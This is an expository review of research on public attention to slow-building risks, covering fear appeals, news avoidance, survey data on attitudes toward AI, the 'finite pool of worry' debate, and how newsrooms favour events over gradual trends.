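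Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) tested this and other predictions in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an average effect (d) of 0.29. As Witte expected, messages that told people what they could do had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). But messages without such advice still worked a little, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

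Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found more support for Witte in a stricter analysis, which included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In these experiments, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. It remains unclear whether fear alone changes anything beyond what people say they intend to do.

Neither analysis can answer this question for slow-building risks. Most of the messages were about health, where the remedy is usually something one person can do, such as seeing a doctor. The participants also read what the researchers gave them. Outside an experiment, people who find climate news frightening can stop reading it, which these experiments could not measure.

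Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy account of climate impacts raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, so participants do not seem to have turned away from the subject. But no intervention got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

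### People who avoid the news

Surveys of news audiences come closer to showing what people do when they are free to turn away. For its Digital News Report 2026, the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford asked 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories whether they actively try to avoid the news. On average, 42% said they sometimes or often did, about the same as a year earlier but up from 29% in 2017. In Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey, the figure was at least 60%.

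These figures probably overstate how many people have stopped following the news. Mitali Mukherjee, director of the Reuters Institute, said in its *Our podcast* (2026) that avoidance is "as much an attitude as it is a behaviour". Someone who reads three newspapers a day but skips reports from Gaza could truthfully say they avoid the news.

In the 2025 edition, the Reuters Institute described two kinds of news avoider. Consistent avoiders tend to have little interest in news and little education, and they might be rationally ignorant. Selective avoiders feel overloaded and protect themselves by avoiding news at certain times or on certain topics, which fits the definition of information avoidance. A 51-year-old British woman told the researchers "It's too much," and described overwhelming horrors on every side.

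Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say they felt powerless about problems such as economic insecurity and climate change. They were also more likely to find the news irrelevant to their lives, hard to follow or a source of toxic arguments. Young people who say they avoid the news because they feel powerless may therefore have other reasons too.

News avoidance can also rise quickly without any obvious change in how capable people feel. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, it rose by 9 percentage points in Norway and 7 in Denmark. The Reuters Institute suggested that the crisis over Greenland's future, which escalated during the 2026 survey, probably contributed. In Norway, heavy coverage of two scandals involving the crown princess may also have contributed. People there seem to have been tired of sudden events rather than gradual ones.

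Even so, avoiding the news probably reduces attention to gradual dangers more than to everyday problems. People who avoid the news still notice inflation at the supermarket, but they hear little about the average temperature of the oceans. The share of people who are very or extremely interested in news has also fallen, from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026 across 46 countries and territories. Over roughly the same period, Americans reported hearing about global warming in the media less often, perhaps partly because more of them had stopped paying attention to the news.

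### Little control over AI, but growing attention

If feeling powerless makes people inattentive, we would expect many Americans to pay little attention to AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults. Fifty-seven percent felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, 30% felt they had some, and 13% quite a bit or a great deal. Sixty-one percent wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier.

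Many Americans also have little faith that anyone else is in control of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. AI is certainly baffling, so these findings are hard to reconcile with Shepherd and Kay's proposal that a baffling problem makes people trust the authorities more.

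Yet people have been hearing more and more about it:

| Year | Had heard or read "a lot" about AI | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 50% |
| 2026 | about half | 52% |

The last figure for concern is from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Concern jumped in 2023 and has barely changed since, while the share of people who had heard a lot about AI kept rising. Young adults don't fit well with the idea that feeling powerless makes people turn away. They are the group most likely to tell the Reuters Institute that they feel powerless over large problems, but Kennedy and colleagues found that 62% of Americans under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those 65 and over.

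These are national averages, so people who feel especially powerless might still be paying less attention than others. The question about control concerned AI in people's own lives, such as a chatbot at the bank, so someone could feel in control of that and still feel helpless about a catastrophe. AI is also hard to ignore, because about half of US adults now use chatbots. But a general sense of powerlessness evidently doesn't prevent a subject from becoming prominent.

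Beliefs about whether the government can cope also vary with politics. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, lack of confidence in government regulation of AI rose by 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. If these beliefs depend this much on which party holds power, they may reflect party loyalty as much as the risk itself.

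### Whether talk of extinction triggers denial of death

Some campaigners think extinction is a special case, because it reminds people that they will die. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that people defend themselves against such reminders by minimising, avoiding or rejecting the message. They suggested that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it. PauseAI makes a similar claim, and compares the hopelessness people can feel after accepting that the risk is real to receiving a cancer diagnosis.

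Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s from Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death* (1973). According to the theory, people cope with the knowledge that they will die by holding on to a worldview that gives their lives meaning, and by feeling that they live up to it. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly.

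In a well-known early test, Rosenblatt and colleagues (1989) asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) combined 277 similar experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the responses the theory predicts, which is a fairly large effect for social psychology.

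The theory did worse in a large replication planned in advance. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated a classic experiment in which Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. They found no such effect among 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020) had objected to an earlier draft, arguing that the team had departed from its own plan and that an effect appeared when the analysis kept to the planned sample sizes. One failed replication doesn't refute a theory, but this one was far larger than the typical study in the literature, and an average over published experiments will be too high if journals preferred positive results.

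Even if the theory is right, people won't necessarily ignore a warning about AI. The typical experiment measured whether people became harsher towards offenders or critics of their country, not whether they ignored a danger. Someone whose worldview centres on protecting her grandchildren might defend it by joining a campaign. Participants also usually wrote about their own death, and thinking about the end of humanity may be different.

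Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the least persuasive theme in a test of campaign messages, but that doesn't show that fear of death was responsible. They also blame people's poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of any personal experience to relate the danger to. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion despite its subject. They attribute this to Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the many viewers who remembered the Second World War. That may be correct, but it makes familiarity the deciding factor rather than death.

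A simpler explanation for the weak response to talk of extinction may be that people think it unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely. In Witte's model, people who think a threat is improbable lose interest at the first step, before they become afraid, so they have nothing to deny. Outright denial also seems rare, since most US voters in the July 2023 poll called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

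### Whether feeling powerless causes neglect

Psychologist Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, told the climate campaigners' network Climate Access that people need to feel that what they do "will make a difference". A person who drives less sees no effect on the climate and gets only the satisfaction of having done right, which Slovic called "a weak motivator". He compared this with genocide, where strong moral values often fail to make people act even though the atrocity is obvious.

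Experiments support part of this explanation. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) found that people felt less good about helping one child when they were also reminded of children they couldn't help. The help did just as much good, so the reminder must have made them feel less good about it. Andre and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how many of their fellow citizens were trying to fight global warming. Telling them the true figure made them more willing to act and more supportive of climate policy. They may have concluded that a joint effort could succeed, or just wanted to do what others do.

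Surveys are much weaker evidence, because low attention could cause low efficacy rather than result from it. A man who ignores climate news because it bores him might give a pollster the better-sounding reason that one person can't make a difference. His neighbour, who follows the subject closely, might feel more capable because she has learned about heat pumps and local planning votes. Their answers would link low efficacy with low attention, but only because attention had affected efficacy. Distrust of government could also cause both low efficacy and low attention.

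A good test would persuade a randomly chosen group that a response to the risk would work, let everyone choose their own news for several months, and then compare what the two groups read and how highly they ranked the issue. None of the experiments above did this. Most measured intentions, donations or small tasks. The log-in studies recorded free choices over a long period, but those choices concerned people's own money.

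Voters' ranking of issues is the hardest thing to explain this way. A voter can do almost nothing about inflation and can hardly protect democracy alone, yet far more voters put each of these problems first than put global warming first. Feeling powerless may well keep worried people from acting, and it probably leads some of them to avoid the news. But it can explain why they put other problems first only if they feel much less powerless about those problems, and nobody has shown that they do.

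## Whether one worry pushes out another

People may put other problems first because they can worry about only so much at once. The psychologist Elke Weber called this limit the "finite pool of worry". Weber (2006) wrote that as people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. She credited the observation to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer (1991).

Some of the early evidence came from farmers in Argentina. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) asked them to plan their crops in two scenarios and to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices. The scenarios were identical except that one included a forecast of La Niña, a climate pattern that would bring a poor growing season. With the forecast, the farmers worried more about the climate, as expected, but less about politics, although nothing political had changed.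 Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate (a correlation of about −0.5).

The farmers rated these worries side by side, so they may have scored each one relative to the others. A farmer who gave the climate a 9 might lower his rating for politics from 7 to 5 to show which matters more this season, even though he fears new taxes as much as before.

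### What each theory predicts

Attention could be limited even if worry is not. A father whose daughter breaks her arm will think of little else that afternoon, but if someone asks about his mortgage, he is as worried about it as before. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2023), called this the "finite pool of attention" hypothesis and tested it against the original "finite pool of worry" hypothesis.

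If worry is finite, a person's worries add up to a fixed total:

money + health + climate + everything else = constant

Suppose a woman has 10 units of worry, with 5 about money, 3 about her health and 2 about the climate. If a pandemic takes up 4 units and her other worries shrink in proportion, her worry about the climate falls from 2 to 1.2. But the hypothesis that worry is limited doesn't specify which worries shrink, so her worry about money could fall by 4 while her worry about the climate stays at 2. A good test therefore has to track several worries.

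If attention is finite, a reader has limited time for news. When the pandemic takes up 20 of the 30 minutes she spends on the news each day, only ten are left for everything else. But pandemic news doesn't necessarily displace other news, because someone stuck at home can read more than usual.

A new threat might also make people more anxious in general, which psychologists call affect generalisation.

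| Theory | Worry about climate change | Attention to climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Falls | Probably falls too |
| Finite pool of attention | Need not change | Falls |
| Affect generalisation | Rises | No clear prediction |

A drop in climate tweets or news stories is compatible with all three theories, so it can't show that worry is finite.

### Climate concern during COVID-19

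The pandemic was a natural experiment, because a large new worry arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to climate opinion. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about how serious it was for the respondent's own family, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by people. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

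Evensen and colleagues asked people how serious climate change was rather than how anxious it made them, and acknowledged that more emotional measures might give a different result. School strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and huge fires in Australia also took place between the surveys, and could have raised concern enough to hide a drop caused by the pandemic. However, ratings changed no differently among people who had heard of these events than among people who hadn't.

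Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" averaged 0.145% in the year to February 2020 and 0.064% from March to August 2020, when 1.511% contained "covid".

The pandemic reduced climate change's share of tweets much more than it reduced the average subject's. If tweets about COVID-19 had displaced all other subjects in proportion, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143%. Many people will have used other words, such as "lockdown", but even if 15% of all tweets were about the pandemic, the same calculation would have left climate change with 0.123%. Perhaps people have limited attention for serious public problems in particular. The pandemic also stopped marches and delayed that year's United Nations climate summit, so there was less climate news to tweet about.

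Facebook users in the United States shared 80% less climate content as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020 (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022, *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*). Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, so a dramatic enough climate event could still draw attention during the pandemic.

Sisco and colleagues tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. An early version of their work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. In that version, people who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried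 about climate change.

One possible reason is that people saw the two dangers as related, but the researchers found that this explained only part of the pattern. Terrorism has even less to do with a virus, yet in the early analysis people also paid less attention to it and worried about it more as cases rose. Attention to the economy and unemployment, however, rose with attention to COVID-19. A new threat seems to draw attention away from unrelated problems and towards those it makes worse.

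These results count against a strictly fixed pool of worry. They don't rule out weaker competition, because someone having a bad week may rate every worry higher, which could hide a fall in one worry's importance relative to the rest. More extreme threats may have a different effect. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about the climate decreases during armed conflicts, though it calls the overall evidence mixed.

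### Why surveys and tweets disagree

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, looked for signs of worry in nearly 19 million tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports that when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about the climate and expressed less fear and anger when they did. The yearly total fell from 8 million tweets in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above*. Smirnov and Hsieh concluded that people have a limited capacity for worry.

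A larger analysis, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), supported them using nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions in climate tweets declined when COVID-19 surged, even after the analysis accounted for hurricanes, wildfires, political events such as the 2020 election, and media coverage of climate change. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, perhaps because people had become used to the pandemic.

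The tone of climate tweets can change without anyone becoming less worried, if the mix of people writing them changes. Suppose there are 100 climate tweets a day, 60 from frightened members of the public and 40 neutral ones from companies and research institutes. When a pandemic arrives, the frightened people remain just as afraid of climate change but tweet mostly about the pandemic, sending only 20 climate tweets a day, while the organisations still send 40. The fearful share of climate tweets falls from 60% to 33%.

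Emotion is also hard to measure from words. The 2025 analysis used three lexicons, which score a text by the emotional words in it. A tweet welcoming the clear skies over an empty city would probably score as cheerful, even if its author expected climate change to get worse.

Surveys have the opposite weakness, because a question can remind people of a worry they have not thought about for weeks. Evensen and colleagues also surveyed people only twice, 14 months apart, so they could have missed a dip that lasted a few days. But people can be concerned about something without tweeting about it, as The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out, and a survey lets them say so. The surveys therefore seem to be better evidence of how worried people are, and the tweets of how much attention they are paying.

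That makes the finite pool of attention the more convincing theory, and it could be enough to explain why people give climate change a low priority. People who are worried about the climate but think about it only when a pollster asks put little pressure on politicians. When a poll asks people to rank issues, a pandemic can also rise to the top and push climate change down without anyone worrying less about the climate.

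It is easy to blame competing news for a decline in attention, however, because there is always other news. Americans reported hearing about global warming in the media most often in 2021–22, during the pandemic, so COVID-19 can't explain the decline since then. Anyone who blames another subject would need to show that attention moved to it.

### After the financial crisis

The idea that people have a finite pool of worry seemed more convincing after the financial crisis of 2008. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber attributed a dip in climate concern in 2001 to the September 11 attacks and another in 2008 to the economic collapse: "We only have so much attention and worry to go around". In October 2009, 35% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that global warming was a very serious problem, down sharply from the year before.

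Belief in warming fell as well as worry about it. The share of people who saw solid evidence that the earth was warming dropped from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. People whose worry has shifted to their jobs have no obvious reason to doubt that the earth is warming, unless doubt makes it easier to stop thinking about the problem.

Some evidence suggests that the economy mattered. *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011) shows that when unemployment rose in a US state, people there searched Google less for "global warming", which is again a measure of attention. *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes* links economic risk to more climate denial among both Democrats and Republicans between 2006 and 2014, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

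Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, however, followed the same 1,043 Americans from 2008 to 2011 and found little sign that those whose finances or local economy had suffered became less convinced about climate change or gave it lower priority. Changes in what politicians told the public fitted the decline in concern better than economic hardship did. Congress was then debating a bill to cap carbon emissions, which most Republicans opposed. Brulle and colleagues (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, found that the state of the economy and cues from political leaders both had large effects on US concern between 2002 and 2010.

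The economy may have affected only some people's opinions on climate change. *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) used a large survey that questioned the same Americans repeatedly, and found a meaningful effect only among those in the labour force. A study of about a thousand people from the general population could easily miss an effect limited to this group.

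COVID-19 also caused a severe recession, yet climate concern held up. Leiserowitz had predicted this in the E&E News article *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, saying that voters would shift their attention to the economy but their attitudes to the climate would stay steady. If a recession were enough to drive out climate concern, concern should have fallen in 2020 much as it did in 2009. However, governments did more to protect incomes in 2020, so the two recessions are not fully comparable.

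### Whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics of warnings about AI existential risk often assume that concern is finite, and fear that talk of extinction leaves less of it for problems such as biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

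*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps that each need evidence. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from current harms. Investment did grow, but ChatGPT may have caused both the growth and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, that wouldn't show that attention to current harms such as bias fell.

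Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity change what individuals think. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three of the groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

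Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk worked as intended, raising AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

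| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in Study 1 or 2 | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four false positives, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would predict. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and deserves some weight, but it did not recur in the third and largest study. That study had no British participants, so an effect confined to the UK remains possible.

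Across the groups in the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and reading about extinction didn't change that order. Emma Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

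The experiments measured concern, which the COVID-19 surveys had already shown to be hard to displace. They couldn't show what happens to attention, because the researchers chose what everyone read and then asked about immediate harms by name. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about facial recognition. To measure the effect of that swap, researchers would need to compare people who read the extinction story with people who read the facial recognition story, rather than with people who read nothing. They would also need to know how often editors make the swap.

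*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also could not show how governments and funders divide their time and money, which can be strictly limited. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, which left one for harms to society such as discrimination. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, had no fixed length, and it covered dangerous capabilities as well as bias, fraud, privacy and jobs.

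## How newsrooms select events over trends

Most people learn about distant dangers from the news, so their attention depends partly on what journalists choose to cover. In *The Structure of Foreign News*, Galtung and Ruge (1965) proposed an explanation of that choice which media researchers still use as a starting point. They compared the world to many radio stations broadcasting at once. A listener turning the dial can't hear everything and tends to stop at a signal that is strong, clear and on a wavelength the radio can receive. Galtung and Ruge suggested that journalists scan events in much the same way.

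### Frequency and the other news factors

Galtung and Ruge defined an event's frequency as the time it takes to unfold and acquire a meaning. An event is more likely to become news if that time matches the publishing cycle. A murder happens between two issues of a daily newspaper, so a reporter can tell the story the next morning. A dam takes years to build, and newspapers ignore it until its inauguration. An event can also be too brief. If a soldier dies every minute in a battle, a daily paper will report the battle rather than each death.

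A slow-building risk almost by definition scores poorly on frequency, which is how closely an event's timescale matches a news outlet's publishing schedule. Weeklies, quarterlies and yearbooks partly make up for this, as Galtung and Ruge acknowledged, but fewer people read them.

Frequency was one of 12 factors that Galtung and Ruge proposed. An event also has to be big enough to pass a threshold, and it is more likely to become news if it has one clear meaning (unambiguity), is rare or unpredicted (unexpectedness) and is bad (negativity). They thought bad news had an advantage partly because of frequency, since it takes far longer to build an airplane than to crash one. They also thought bad news is more surprising in a culture that takes progress for granted. Where people expect decline, good news should be more surprising, as when reporters seize on the slightest improvement in a dying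 statesman's condition. A climate that gets a little worse each year is bad news without the advantage of surprise.

Galtung and Ruge then proposed that the factors add up:

newsworthiness = F₁ + F₂ + … + F₁₂

Each factor counts as 1 if the event has it and 0 if not, and events with higher totals are more likely to become news. One factor can make up for the lack of another. If an event needed six points to get into the paper, it could score exactly six in 924 ways, which may be why readers don't notice any pattern.

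Galtung and Ruge had thin evidence for their account of news selection. They collected 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and looked for signs that stories lacking one newsworthy feature made up for it with another. They expected ordinary people to appear in more negative news than leaders, because ordinary people lack the advantage of rank, and found this in 23 of 27 comparisons. In the Cyprus coverage, for example, Britain's top leaders mostly appeared in positive contexts and ordinary Britons in negative ones.

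But they never tested whether high-scoring events were more likely to be published, which would have required a list of the events that newspapers ignored. *International News*, a 1974 critique, objected that most tests of the theory neglected data from outside the media. It added that the theory might be impossible to disprove. Whenever a newspaper covers an event that seemed unlikely to be chosen, a defender can find some other factor that compensated.

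### A plane crash and a warmer year

A hypothetical British editor could score two stories this way. In one, an airliner crashes near Manchester and kills 150 people, none of them famous. In the other, the planet's long-term average temperature is a few hundredths of a degree higher than a year ago.

| News factor | The story gets a point if it | Plane crash | A year's warming |
|---|---|---|---|
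| Frequency | unfolds between two issues | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold | is big enough to notice | 1 | 0 |
| Unambiguity | has one clear meaning | 1 | 0 |
| Meaningfulness | is close or relevant to readers | 1 | 1 |
| Consonance | fits what journalists expect | 0 | 1 |
| Unexpectedness | is rare or unpredicted | 1 | 0 |
| Continuity | continues a subject already in the news | 0 | 1 |
| Composition | balances the day's other stories | 0 | 0 |
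| Elite nations | involves a powerful country | 1 | 1 |
| Elite people | involves powerful or famous people | 0 | 0 |
| Persons | has individuals at its centre | 1 | 0 |
| Negativity | is bad | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **5** |

If a story needs six points to be covered, the crash qualifies easily with eight and the warming narrowly misses with five. Several of these scores are debatable. Warming gets a point for elite nations only because it affects them along with everyone else, and a stricter editor would give it a total of four. The factors probably also deserve different weights, since a crash that kills 150 people will get far more than 1.6 times the coverage of a small rise in temperature.

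Suppose the secretary-general of the United Nations holds a press conference in January to announce that the past year was the hottest on record. Warming gains three points because the announcement takes an hour, a record passes the threshold, and the secretary-general is a powerful person. Its score rises to 8, the same as the crash's, although the atmosphere has not changed. A trend can therefore become news if somebody turns it into an event.

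### Revising the list

In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) checked how well the 12 factors described ordinary newspapers by reading 1,276 stories that led the news pages of the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* in March 1999. They found frequency in 472 stories (37%), unambiguity in 589, elite people in 588 and negativity in 454. Only 173 stories clearly passed the threshold for size.

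They dropped frequency and unambiguity from their own list because both seemed to depend on how journalists wrote the story. A reporter can pick one small event out of a long process, or write a clear opening paragraph about something as ambiguous as NATO's bombing of Serbia. Their ten replacement criteria were the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-ups and the newspaper's own agenda.

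In *What is news?* (2016), Harcup and O'Neill repeated an earlier study of news values, using 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014. Bad news was the most common value, appearing in 62% of stories, followed by surprise (49%) and entertainment (47%). Magnitude appeared in 23% and good news in 19%. They added five values to the earlier list: exclusivity, conflict, drama, strong pictures or sound, and "shareability" on social media.

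The stories without a clear date in 1999 don't show that newspapers had stopped preferring events to trends, because many were about soap stars, pets and other light subjects rather than gradual change. Both studies also covered only published stories, so neither measured how many trends editors turned down. Journalists also still care about timing. Caple and Bednarek (2013), in *Delving into the Discourse*, describe interviews in 63 countries in which senior journalists and journalism teachers treated timeliness, interest and clarity as the three things information must have to be news.

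### Pegs, beats and deadlines

In practice, newsrooms apply frequency by looking for a news peg, a dated occurrence that gives them a reason to run a story now. A reporter at a regional newspaper might want to write about falling groundwater. Her editor might agree that it matters but ask why they should run it today. She would have no answer, because the water has been falling for 15 years and will still be falling next month. The editor would not ask this about a warehouse fire that afternoon, because the fire is itself a news peg.

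Reporters usually work a beat, an institution or subject that they cover regularly. Courts, police forces and parliaments suit this arrangement because they produce verdicts, arrests and votes on known dates. Gradual changes in groundwater don't produce such events. If the newspaper has an environment reporter, she has a reason to keep following these changes, but she still needs an event to report.

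Deadlines also favor events over trends. Galtung and Ruge noted that one interview can be enough for a story about a person, whereas a story about a social structure requires data and many interviews. Covering a fire takes an hour and a call to the fire chief, while a story about groundwater might take a week. Harcup and O'Neill cite the media researcher Sigurd Allern's proposal that the more a story costs, the less likely newsrooms are to pursue it.

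Space is also limited. A newspaper has a set number of pages and a bulletin a set number of minutes, so a story about groundwater has to compete with whatever else happened that day. A fire will be old news within days, but the groundwater story can wait, so an editor can sensibly postpone it every day for months without ever deciding to reject it. Websites have nearly unlimited room, but they still have a limited number of reporters and limited space at the top of the home page.

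People who want coverage know that newsrooms favor events, so they supply them. The linguist Allan Bell, who also worked as a journalist, suggested in 1991 that a story is more likely to get into the news if journalists can schedule it in advance and if somebody has already written text they can use. Press conferences and press releases meet these conditions. Harcup and O'Neill found fewer unexpected stories in 1999 than they had anticipated, and thought this might be because so much newsgathering revolves around a diary of arranged events.

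Campaigners for a neglected cause can use the same methods by timing a report for a summit or an anniversary. AI companies do something similar when they launch a model on a chosen date. Official statistics may be the most reliable news peg. Prices rise gradually, but statistical offices publish an inflation figure every month, which gives newsrooms a regular event to report.

The European Union's Copernicus climate service also publishes a global temperature every month, so a shortage of news pegs can't fully explain why climate change ranks so far below the cost of living. The inflation figure also bears on readers' own spending in a way the temperature figure doesn't.

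### What readers click on

Journalists may also choose bad news because readers want it. The best experimental evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that pioneered click-bait. Between 2013 and 2015 Upworthy routinely wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks (*Negativity drives online news consumption*, 2023).

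The researchers used a dictionary to count positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. Even this small effect could matter to an editor who chooses among headlines all day.

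Upworthy randomized which headline each visitor saw but not the wording, so a headline with "awful" in it probably differed from its rivals in other ways as well. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but not for other features such as humour and curiosity.

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words reduced clicks and the result for angry words was inconclusive. An editor who wants clicks therefore has a reason to prefer bad news, but not necessarily to run frightening headlines about the end of civilisation.

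These experiments compared different headlines for the same story, so they can't show whether readers would choose a plane crash over a temperature trend. What people share gives a rough idea of the subjects they like, which include more than bad news. Harcup and O'Neill looked at 25 of the British news stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014, including a set of icicle pictures that was the most popular on Facebook. They classed 17 as entertainment, 16 as surprising and 14 as bad news, while only three concerned the power elite.

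Harcup and O'Neill cite research on the five largest newspapers in the Netherlands, which found that clicks affected which stories journalists selected. But readers can click only on published stories, so click counts provide little information about demand for stories that nobody wrote.

### What Americans die from and what they read about

Comparing coverage with something countable, such as deaths, can show the result of these choices. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) made this comparison for the United States in 2023. It looked at the 12 leading causes of death, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. These 15 causes accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. It then counted articles about each cause in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the website of Fox News.

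Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths and terrorism killed 16 people. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times its share.

The three outlets' coverage was very similar. Fox News gave somewhat more space to homicide and the *New York Times* to terrorism, but these differences were small compared with the gap between any outlet's coverage and the death statistics. In the methods document for *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) repeated the search with more than 200 American news sources and found similar results, with a little more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and a little less of terrorism.

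The ratio for terrorism is much less meaningful than it looks. Sixteen deaths were about 0.0007% of the total, so even if terrorism had received only 1% of the coverage, the ratio would have been almost 1,500. The article count also included terrorism in foreign conflicts, and Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, but the death count covered only American deaths. This mismatch raises the ratio further.

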